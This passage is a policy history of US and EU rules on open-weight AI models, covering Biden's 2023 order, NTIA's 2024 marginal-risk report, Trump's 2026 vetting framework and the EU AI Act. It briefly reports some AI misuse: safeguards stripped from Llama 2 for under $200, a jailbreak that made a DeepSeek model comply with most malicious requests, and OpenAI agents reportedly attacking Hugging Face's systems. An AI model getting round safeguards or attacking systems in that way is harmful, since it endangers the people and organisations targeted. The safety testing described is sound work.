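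Democrats will still need four Republican senators to join them to end debate on a bill, and if Trump vetoed it, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House to override him. The FRONTIER Act had the potential to win support from both parties, but Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote it with Obernolte, now disagrees with him about state laws, among other things. In November she was redrafting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. She also wanted wider incident reporting, and new disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

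## The 2023 executive order: reporting duties for large models, a study for open weights

On 30 October 2023, midway through Schumer's forums, President Biden acted without waiting for Congress and signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal departments. It needs no vote in Congress, but it must rest on powers the president already has, and a later president can revoke it.

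Two sections mattered most to open developers. In section 4.2 Biden required companies to report on very large models, and in section 4.6 he ordered a study of models whose weights anyone can download.

### What companies had to report

The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines these as general models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples include a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to acquire biological weapons and one that finds and exploits software flaws automatically. A model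 meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards, which users of an open model can remove.

Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training, and how they secured it against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws, and the steps they had taken to make the model safer

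NIST had 270 days to write guidance for the tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had already run for certain dangers, including a model helping with biological weapons or replicating itself.

Biden also set a compute threshold that applied until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

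Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. This duty applied once a cluster in one data centre reached a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs would take longer because they achieve only part of the theoretical maximum.

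Biden required companies, individuals and "other organizations" to report computing clusters, but he required only companies to report models. A university or a non-profit group such as EleutherAI could therefore have argued that it did not have to report a model, however large.

Nothing in section 4.2 stopped or delayed a release. A company did not need approval to train a model or publish its weights, and poor test results did not trigger a ban. It could file its report and post the weights on the same day. The report had to describe how the company protected the weights, a requirement probably written with closed models in mind, since publishing the weights would make that description out of date.

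### How far open models were from the threshold

No leading open model of 2023 came close to 10²⁶ operations. Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released that September, was one of the largest. It had 180 billion weights, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that gives

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴

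or about 4% of the threshold. The table applies the same calculation to Meta's largest Llama 2 model and to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released nine months after Biden signed the order.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.8% |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 4% |
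| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |

These are rough estimates, but even a twofold error would leave all three models below the threshold. The last row gives some support to the campaigners' complaint that a fixed threshold will eventually cover ordinary models. Training Llama 3.1 took about 45 times as much computation as training Llama 2 had a year earlier, and a further increase of less than threefold would have made its successor reportable. The Commerce Department could have raised the threshold, since Biden had told it to update the technical conditions regularly.

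The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one and more likely to affect a small developer. Llama 2's training used more than eight times the computation set by the biological threshold, but Meta had trained it on ordinary text, so that threshold did not apply. A start-up that used an eighth of Llama 2's computation to train a model on DNA sequences would have had to report.

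### What Biden asked about open weights

Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and report to the president on dual-use foundation models with "widely available" weights. Biden asked about the risks when people remove a model's safeguards or train it further, the benefits for innovation and research, including safety research, and "policy and regulatory recommendations". The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, eventually published the finding that the evidence did not yet justify restricting weights.

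Section 4.6 has no compute threshold, so the study could cover a model the size of Llama 2 if it was capable enough, even though Meta did not have to report it.

Section 4.4, a less noticed part of the order, came closer to restricting the publication of models. Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same order that commissioned the study of open weights thus also required the department to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help make such weapons.

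The order met some of the campaign's four demands but not others. It did not require licences, and it did not ban the publication of weights. But it gave open developers no lighter duties than closed ones, and it based the reporting duty on a model's size rather than its use. The campaigners lost on the compute threshold, and Romney's group of senators and California's SB 1047 later used the same number.

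### Whether the campaign turned a restriction into a study

The campaigners may have persuaded Biden's staff to replace a planned restriction on open weights with a study, but this is unproven without an earlier draft that contained the restriction or an official's account of removing it.

Officials appear to have discussed restrictions outside the order. In October 2023 Karen Hao reported in The Atlantic, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commerce Department was considering "a new blockade on a broad category of general-purpose AI programs". A footnote to Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) includes this passage and quotes Alan Estevez, who ran the department's export controls, as saying in December 2023 that he had a team working on large language models. Hao's report makes it more plausible that open developers had something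 to fear, but it does not describe a draft of the order. Estevez was still considering the matter more than a month after Biden signed the order, so the study evidently had not replaced those discussions.

The wider campaign started early enough to have influenced the order. Meta (2023) published a statement supporting its open approach in July, with signatories including Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and LeCun testified in September. But section 4.6 uses little of the campaign's language. It refers to "widely available" weights rather than open source, and it pairs "substantial benefits to innovation" with "substantial security risks", much as Blumenthal and Hawley had weighed the benefits and risks of openness in their June letter to Zuckerberg.

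Some campaigners' later remarks count against the idea that they shaped the section. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), a podcast from the same firm, discussed how early AI policy had caught technologists "off guard". Lobbyists sometimes complain about a text they helped to soften, but they would be unlikely to remember being taken by surprise if they had quietly won a major concession.

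Their surprise does not rule out influence by others. According to the Press Herald, officials and the leaders of large technology companies had held high-level meetings about AI for months. Tan complained that smaller companies had too little say, but Meta was a large company and could have argued for open weights in private, whether or not officials listened to venture capitalists.

The order's legal basis helps to explain why Biden did not require licences for AI models. He based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. No statute created a licence for AI models, and senators were still proposing one. The lack of a licensing law explains less well why he did not ban the publication of weights, because he might have used export controls to do so.

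Officials might well have asked for a study of open weights without any pressure from the campaign. In October 2023 they disagreed about the issue and had little evidence. Biden also used the order to commission many other studies, including one on biosecurity from the National Academies and another on ways to label AI-generated content.

### The letter to Biden

Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Biden about the order after he had signed it. In *Open Source AI*, a blog post dated 3 November, McNamara (2023) mentions that the letter had recently been sent and that it expressed concern about potential restrictions on open-source AI. The signatories included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Amjad Masad of the software company Replit and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, who had tweeted after the announcement that "AI regulation is a terrible idea".

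Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told the Press Herald that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He and Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, also thought the order could affect the open-source community. The newspaper's description of the order as a plan for "testing and approval guidelines" may help explain the alarm, but companies did not need approval to release a model. Falcon was at about 4% of the threshold, so the reporting duty was a concern for future models, except for developers working on biology.

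The letter therefore cannot have caused Biden to choose a study over a restriction. It may have influenced what followed, because the Commerce Department could still change the threshold and had not yet begun its consultation. Casado said the order had shown engineers and entrepreneurs that regulation could come sooner than they expected. He said most of them had been following the debate from afar rather than lobbying politicians.

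### Revocation and a new order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This ended the reporting duty and its threshold. Open-source advocates disliked the rule, but their arguments may have had little to do with its removal, because the order Trump used, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", also cancelled many of his predecessor's other decisions.

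In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and limited its release. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary system for vetting such models.

The drafting of Trump's 2026 order is better documented. He had planned to sign a version in May that asked for 90 days of access to a model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). He postponed signing, and the final version asks for no more than 30 days. Slaughter and May attribute the change to industry concerns about innovation and competitiveness. Industry pressure did therefore weaken an executive order on AI, but this happened in 2026, and the longer delay would have affected mainly closed developers.

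The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. This is close to the campaign's first demand, and the words "publication" and "distribution" fit open weights well. But opponents of licensing outside the campaign wanted the same thing, and the order never mentions open weights.

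| | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 (2023) | Executive Order 14409, section 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological sequences | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Who decides | The developer can work it out | The director of the National Security Agency |
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Information and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
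| Open-weight models | Same duties as closed models | Exempt, according to press reports |

The new threshold depends on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it, which partly resolves the campaigners' old complaint. But developers can no longer check for themselves whether a model meets the threshold, and have to ask the government instead.

The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner's open questions included which models the framework covered and who had access to the text.

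That label has some basis. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterwards (Ramkumar 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). OpenAI delayed its latest tools while officials completed the framework. Companies had also recently seen the government use other powers. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its users on 12 June, according to Slaughter and May. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, although non-US organisations still could not use Mythos freely.

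Still, refusing to take part in the vetting is legal, unlike releasing a model without a required licence. This kind of pressure also works only if a company has something it can switch off, so it would not work on a published open model.

### The exemption for open models

Officials described the framework to technology companies at a closed White House meeting on 4 August. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would not apply to open-source and open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). "Lower-cost" in the headline describes open models in general and is not a condition for exemption.

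The Wall Street Journal's report mentioned only open models made by US companies. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese ones would also be exempt. Both accounts can be true if the framework covers only closed American models with leading cyber capabilities, as Ramkumar describes it. The framework's text is unpublished, so all of this depends on anonymous sources.

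The exemption makes practical sense. Under the order, a company gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This works for closed developers, which can give access to a few customers at a time, but developers that post weights online usually release them to everyone at once. After an open model is published, the government can also download the weights and test it without the developer's help.

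Who sought the exemption is less clear. On 24 July, eleven days before the meeting, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and about twenty other companies and groups published a letter asking lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia, Other US Tech Giants Champion Open Weight AI Models* (2026) reported that Andreessen Horowitz also signed, and TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI signed later. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were reportedly at the August meeting. Their motive and access to officials are only circumstantial evidence that any of them asked for this exemption.

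In 2023 OpenAI had proposed licensing and Microsoft had endorsed it, so the companies had not simply taken over that year's campaign. By 2026 Microsoft's chief executive was arguing that open models would help customers control their AI costs. Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, also argues that businesses could avoid "paying frontier-model prices for every task". Hugging Face, one of the original campaigners, had a newer argument. It said that after OpenAI's agents attacked its systems in July, it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restricted their use for cybersecurity.

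Semafor reported that officials had generally left smaller open developers out of the discussions, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the two organisations leading the effort, had joined Mozilla's 2024 appeal for caution about regulating open models.

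Competition with China may explain the exemption better than lobbying does. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, had released a powerful open model, Kimi K3, in July. The week before the meeting, Trump said he did not want restrictions that would leave the country "second to China". The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* quoted the remark and judged that the exemption was likely aimed at keeping the United States competitive. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. That motive would explain exempting American open models more readily than Chinese ones, but the framework is voluntary, and American officials had no easy way to make Moonshot submit its models for testing.

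Some officials in Washington had considered restricting open-weight models, and the prospect drew objections from across the technology industry, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper called the exemption a setback for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted mandatory reviews of open and closed models alike. The report is evidence that restrictions were under discussion before the exemption appeared, and no one has shown the same for section 4.6 of Biden's order. But it concerns lobbying in 2026, and the 2023 campaign at most helped to make the arguments familiar.

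The exemption would meet the campaign's third demand, for lighter duties on open developers, but it is not a law, so officials could withdraw it without a vote. It also does not protect open developers from other measures. In July the administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese makers of open models over alleged theft of American technology. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, have also signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

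## The Commerce Department's 2024 report on open weights

In section 4.6 of his order, Biden assigned the study of open weights to the head of the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), Alan Davidson. Davidson had earlier worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), run Google's Washington office, directed the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America and served as a vice-president of Mozilla. All four organisations submitted comments to the study.

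Davidson launched work on the report in a speech to CDT on 13 December 2023. According to Aaronson, he promised recommendations that would seek to "maximize the value of open source AI tools while minimizing the harms". He therefore treated open models as valuable before NTIA had consulted the public.

### The consultation

NTIA (2024) published its request for comment in the Federal Register on 26 February and accepted comments until 27 March. Aaronson thought a month might have been too short for some people. The request asked 52 questions under nine headings, including how the risks of publishing weights compare with those of keeping them private, and how long an open model takes to match a closed one. Most respondents concentrated on one or two questions, and a few sent tweets or artwork. Databricks, a data-processing company, was among the few to answer all 52.

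NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments. Aaronson removed the duplicates and sorted the remaining 326 by type of author. Individuals wrote 241 (74%), companies 30, think tanks and university groups 25, non-profits 17, trade associations 9 and others 4. About a third of the individuals stayed anonymous. Most respondents favoured open models, though many also described risks.

This majority is poor evidence of what the public wanted. Aaronson found that most commenters had a direct stake in the matter and very few were consumers. The 2023 YouGov poll suggested that the public held the opposite view.

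OpenAI gave NTIA a practical argument for keeping weights private. It had recently worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the weights had been downloadable, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI seeing them. OpenAI still supported open release in some cases and had published the weights of several smaller systems, including its speech-recognition model Whisper.

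### Marginal risk

Many respondents asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing a model adds beyond that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. For example, a model adds little risk by repeating dangerous instructions that people can already find with a search engine.

The fullest version of the argument appeared in early 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. They and their co-authors set out six steps for assessing a claim that open models make some kind of misuse worse:

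1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps can be applied to phishing, in which criminals use emails to trick people into giving up their passwords. Criminals already write such emails by hand or with closed models, and email filters already stop many of them. Showing that an open model can write a convincing email is therefore weak evidence against open release. A critic would also have to show that more phishing emails get through as a result, and that better filters could not stop them.

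Kapoor and his colleagues applied the steps to published research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concluded that the research was too limited to show how much risk open models added, or that they added none.

In symbols, the marginal risk of publishing a model is

M = H(published) − H(withheld)

where H is the expected harm, given the tools and defences that exist in either case. A regulator who looks only at the first term will blame open weights for harm that would have happened anyway.

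*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA's report from the study, adopted this approach and set three conditions that a risk had to meet to count as marginal. The risk had to be greater when a large model's weights were public than when they were private. It had to be greater than the risk from other technologies and from smaller AI models, which NTIA took to mean those with fewer than 10 billion weights. And it had to come from future releases, in addition to any risk from weights already in circulation.

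The second condition leaves out some of the best-documented harm. People make fake sexual images, including images of children, with open models well below 10 billion weights. NTIA described this abuse at length, but restricting large models would do little to prevent it.

The third condition has a different weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If the risk of some kind of attack stands at 10 on an arbitrary scale and five models published in turn each add 2, the total doubles even though no single release has a marginal risk above 2. NTIA partly anticipated this, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another, but it did not say how to count the accumulated risk.

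Critics objected, more basically, that a low marginal risk today is little evidence of the risk from later models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that no published study had tested large models deliberately trained on material such as the virology literature. It also cited Evo, a model for designing DNA and proteins. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. A developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability was therefore "far from final". NTIA also cited an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

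NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after the developer had released it, when a restriction would no longer work. Waiting for evidence could therefore allow an open model to do serious damage before the government had grounds to act.

Defenders of the rule can reply that restrictions also do harm. NTIA thought restrictions would slow safety research and might push developers to move abroad, and that a ban in one country would achieve little if developers elsewhere kept publishing weights. It also expected some warning of new abilities, because closed models tend to acquire them first. Officials could test those models and prepare before open ones caught up.

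Much then depends on the length of the gap, which respondents disagreed about. The Center for AI Policy estimated about 18 months, and Unlearn.AI six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes its own models, wrote that open developers had once needed about 28 months to approach a leading closed model but had recently needed only eight. Stability AI presented this as progress, but a shorter gap would also give officials less time to react. Meta and EleutherAI thought nobody could estimate the gap reliably.

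### What NTIA recommended

NTIA published the report on 30 July 2024. It compared three policies: restricting the weights of large models, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

Restricting open weights could have meant a ban on publication, export controls, official approval before release, or a staged release in which access widens as the developer checks for problems. NTIA accepted that such measures might make biological weapons harder to develop and keep advanced models from hostile states. Besides the practical drawbacks, it noted a possible constitutional obstacle, since CDT, Mozilla and others argued that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment, as some courts have held for software code. NTIA did not decide whether they were right.

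At the other extreme, the government could have left open models to the industry or subsidised them. NTIA thought this would burden developers least but leave officials unable to track the risks or prepare for them.

NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open-weight models. It found that the evidence could not establish that restrictions were currently appropriate, "nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". Campaigners tended to quote only the first half of this finding. NTIA's press release also emphasized the part more favorable to open weights, describing the recommendations as "embracing openness".

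The monitoring had three stages. In the first, the government would collect evidence by doing its own research, supporting outside researchers, and using audits and disclosures, which it could make compulsory where appropriate. NTIA wanted many of the audits to cover closed models, since these best indicated what open ones would soon be able to do. It also wanted officials to decide which models needed testing before anyone published their weights.

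In the second stage, officials would compare the evidence with thresholds they had set for each risk. They would also track the gap between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". NTIA warned against relying on a single number such as a model's size or training computation. For example, Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests, although only the older model was large enough to meet the definition in Biden's order.

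In the third stage, the government would act on risks that clearly outweighed the benefits. It could restrict access to a class of models, require a licence before release, or order websites that host the models to remove them. It could instead leave the models unrestricted and reduce the risk by other means, such as controlling laboratory materials or improving email filters.

In an appendix, NTIA illustrated how this might work with the example of a terrorist who wants to build a weapon with a model's help. The response depends on how much expertise the person still needs and how easily they can buy the materials.

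| Where the materials come from | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three measures | Any of the three | Any of the three | Restrict materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Restrict models or materials | Restrict materials |
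| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Restrict models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Restrict models | Restrict models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The three measures are restricting certain classes of model (both open weights and access to closed models), restricting materials, and tightening security when customers fine-tune closed models (train them further on their own data). Restricting models is an option in 11 of the table's 16 cells. It is the only option in two of those, where the law already controls the materials strictly. NTIA meant the table as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists.

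The report temporarily met the campaign's second demand, for no ban on publishing weights. It did not meet the first, because NTIA listed licences among the tools the government should keep available. It partly met the fourth, for rules on uses, because NTIA asked officials to consider whether they could better prevent each harm where it occurs. The result on lighter duties for open developers was mixed. Closed developers would have faced more of the audits, but some open developers would have had to test their models before release.

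### How much NTIA took from the campaign

Aaronson compares the consultation to talking to a brick wall. The only evidence she found that NTIA had used the comments was one speech by Davidson, and she writes that the report contained no details of the public response. She tried to ask the agency about this, but in October 2024 it cancelled a planned discussion with her.

Her criticism of the process is fair, but she is wrong about the report's contents. NTIA quoted dozens of comments in its endnotes. One endnote quotes 17 submissions on marginal risk to support the main text's statement that commenters "generally agreed" with the approach. NTIA did not explain how, if at all, the comments had changed its mind. It quoted mainly organisations and a few experts, although individuals had sent most of the responses.

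Quotation alone is weak evidence of influence. Here, though, NTIA adopted the idea it was citing, and its wording is close to several submissions.

| Who commented | What they wrote | What NTIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Debates about safety and open models "should center marginal risk" | Made marginal risk the basis of its analysis |
| CDT | Compare open models with closed models, the internet and smaller models | Used all three comparisons in its conditions |
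| GitHub | Evidence of marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions" | Agreed, as far as current models were concerned |
| Databricks | Allow open weights "even at the frontier level" | Allowed them for now, without promising to do so in future |
| Johns Hopkins | Impose no export controls today, but prepare them in case of need | Kept restrictions available for later |

The CDT entry is the closest match. Most of those who wrote about marginal risk mentioned closed models and existing technology. CDT also mentioned smaller models, whose spread would be much harder to control. NTIA's second condition includes the comparison with smaller models too, but NTIA may have reached it independently, because Biden's order already limited the study to large models.

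The idea of marginal risk had reached the agency by 21 March 2024, six days before the consultation closed. In a speech that day at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Davidson said that "one thing we have already learned" was the importance of focusing on the marginal risks and benefits of open weights. He cannot have learned this from Mozilla and CDT's joint letter recommending the approach, which is dated 25 March, or from Databricks' comment, which was submitted on the 27th.

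He could have learned it from earlier comments, private meetings or Kapoor's paper, which had come out weeks before. A Stanford policy brief had made a similar argument in December. Kapoor's paper had 25 authors, including people from GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Meta and CDT, so it came partly from the campaign. NTIA cited the paper repeatedly, and when it recommended looking beyond the model for ways to reduce harm, it also cited an essay by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton authors who had opposed licensing in 2023.

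This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the record of Congress or in Biden's order. Campaigners and their academic allies proposed a specific method before the report appeared, and the official in charge said publicly that he had learned how important it was. He had some reason to flatter the people he was consulting, but his agency then used the method in the report.

The method's effect on the outcome is less clear. Support for that outcome extended well beyond the campaign, to the US Chamber of Commerce, the software trade group BSA and Microsoft, which had endorsed licensing in 2023. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, told NTIA that responsibly developed open models were likely to be less prone to misuse, on the whole, than models outsiders could not audit. Even Johns Hopkins, one of the more worried respondents, did not ask for immediate controls. NTIA also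 believed that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did, though it noted AlphaFold, Google's protein-structure model, as a possible exception.

Davidson had worked for Mozilla, CDT and the Open Technology Institute, so he already knew the case for openness without an open letter. Public-interest groups had shared his outlook since the disputes over the early internet, and it probably influenced the report more than any one submission did. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) welcomed the agency's "broad approach".

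NTIA would probably have advised against immediate restrictions even without the campaign, but the campaign influenced the standard of proof. NTIA asked what open weights add to existing dangers, so anyone who wanted a restriction had to produce comparative evidence, which hardly existed in 2024. If it had asked whether a developer could show that an irreversible release was safe, the same lack of evidence would have favoured restriction.

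### From tolerating open weights to promoting them

The finding influenced, or was at least consistent with, the Commerce Department's next major decision. In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, the department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set the first export controls on model weights, covering closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The department exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This second exemption applied the idea of marginal risk to exports, since controlling a closed model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply.

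In July 2025 the administration went further. *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for federal agencies, promised a "supportive environment" for open models and left developers to choose between open and closed release. It also called for better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and gave NTIA the job of encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to use open models. NTIA's report a year earlier had set out three policies and proposed the second, which was to monitor open models for danger. The government had now moved to the third, which was to promote them.

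America's AI Action Plan contained some of the 2023 campaigners' arguments. It said that open models might become global standards, as Yann LeCun had told senators in 2023. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a powerful open model, R1, in January 2025, and the White House feared that the world would build on Chinese models if American ones were not available. Competition with China could have produced the same policy without a campaign, although the campaigners had already supplied an argument for it.

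Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the dispute harder to settle. That month, the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* urged the government not to impose premature restrictions, a position similar to NTIA's in 2024 that the government should wait for better evidence. However, NTIA was writing about the models available in 2024, and it expected officials to keep checking whether its conclusion still held.

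Under NTIA's third condition, Kimi K3 also weakened the case for restricting American developers. Once anyone can download a powerful Chinese model, an American one of similar ability adds little risk. K3 may still have raised the total risk, but an American restriction could not have prevented its release. The sanctions that officials were considering over alleged theft of technology might deter Moonshot from publishing a successor or make it harder for American companies to do business with Moonshot, but they would not remove the copies of K3 already in use. The theft allegations are also separate from the question of public risk, because a model can be harmless to the public and still have been built with stolen technology.

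Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. These reviews would have met the objection that NTIA had conceded in its report, because they would have taken place before release. They had to be compulsory because a developer that expects to fail a review has little reason to volunteer for one. The administration's vetting framework is voluntary and reportedly exempts open models, so it does not meet the objection.

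### What became of the monitoring

The government built only parts of the monitoring system that NTIA had recommended. NTIA had warned in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them. It had counted the reports that large developers owed under Biden's order as a source of evidence, but these stopped when Trump revoked the order six months after NTIA's warning.

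Testing continued under the Trump administration, which in June 2025 renamed the AI Safety Institute that the Commerce Department had set up within NIST the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to evaluate American and Chinese models for threats to national security. That September, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model was ahead on most tests, by the widest margins in software engineering and cybersecurity. When the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

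CAISI covers part of the first two stages by collecting evidence about open models and measuring how far they trail closed ones, a gap NTIA called the runway. But its comparison largely served to warn Americans against using DeepSeek, and none of its findings would have triggered a restriction.

NTIA wanted a list of specific risks, each with warning signs, a threshold and possible responses, so that officials would not have to improvise after a dangerous release. No agency has published such a list for open weights. The 2026 vetting framework has a threshold, but reportedly only for closed models. Its results could still give officials early warning of what open models will be able to do, as NTIA suggested in 2024, but it is not publicly known whether anyone uses them for that purpose.

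## What the EU AI Act exempts for open-source models

The European Union put its rules into a statute, the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, whereas American policy on open weights rested on executive orders and agency reports that a new president could discard. Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act give open-source developers lighter duties, and recitals 102 to 104 explain the reasoning. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but impose no duties of their own.

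The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a model or system and puts it on the European market. Some fall on the deployer, such as an employer who uses the system at work.

### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they involve prohibited practices, are high-risk, or have transparency duties under Article 50. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. Article 50 covers chatbots, whose providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and generators of synthetic images, sound and text.

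An open-source program for screening job applicants must meet the same requirements as a closed one, including risk management and human oversight. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exemption for open-source systems "surprisingly limited".

The Act's open-source exemption mostly covers products such as spam filters, which face few requirements anyway. The main duty of a closed-source provider of such products is to promote knowledge of AI among its staff. The EU weakened this duty in 2026, and providers no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

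### Suppliers of tools and components

Companies that build high-risk AI systems usually rely on other people's software, and Article 25(4) requires them to make a written agreement with each supplier about the information, technical access and help they need to comply with the Act. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, exempts suppliers who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. Without this exemption, a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library might have to negotiate with every company that uses it in a high-risk product.

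Recital 89 of the Act encourages these developers to publish model cards and data sheets (short descriptions of a model or dataset), but they do not have to.

The exception does not cover general-purpose models. Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool from an open-source library and an open-weight language model. It needs no agreement with the library's authors, but on a plain reading it does need one with the model's developer, who may not know that the company has downloaded the weights. The Act provides no procedure for making these agreements when a developer has thousands of anonymous users.

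### General-purpose models

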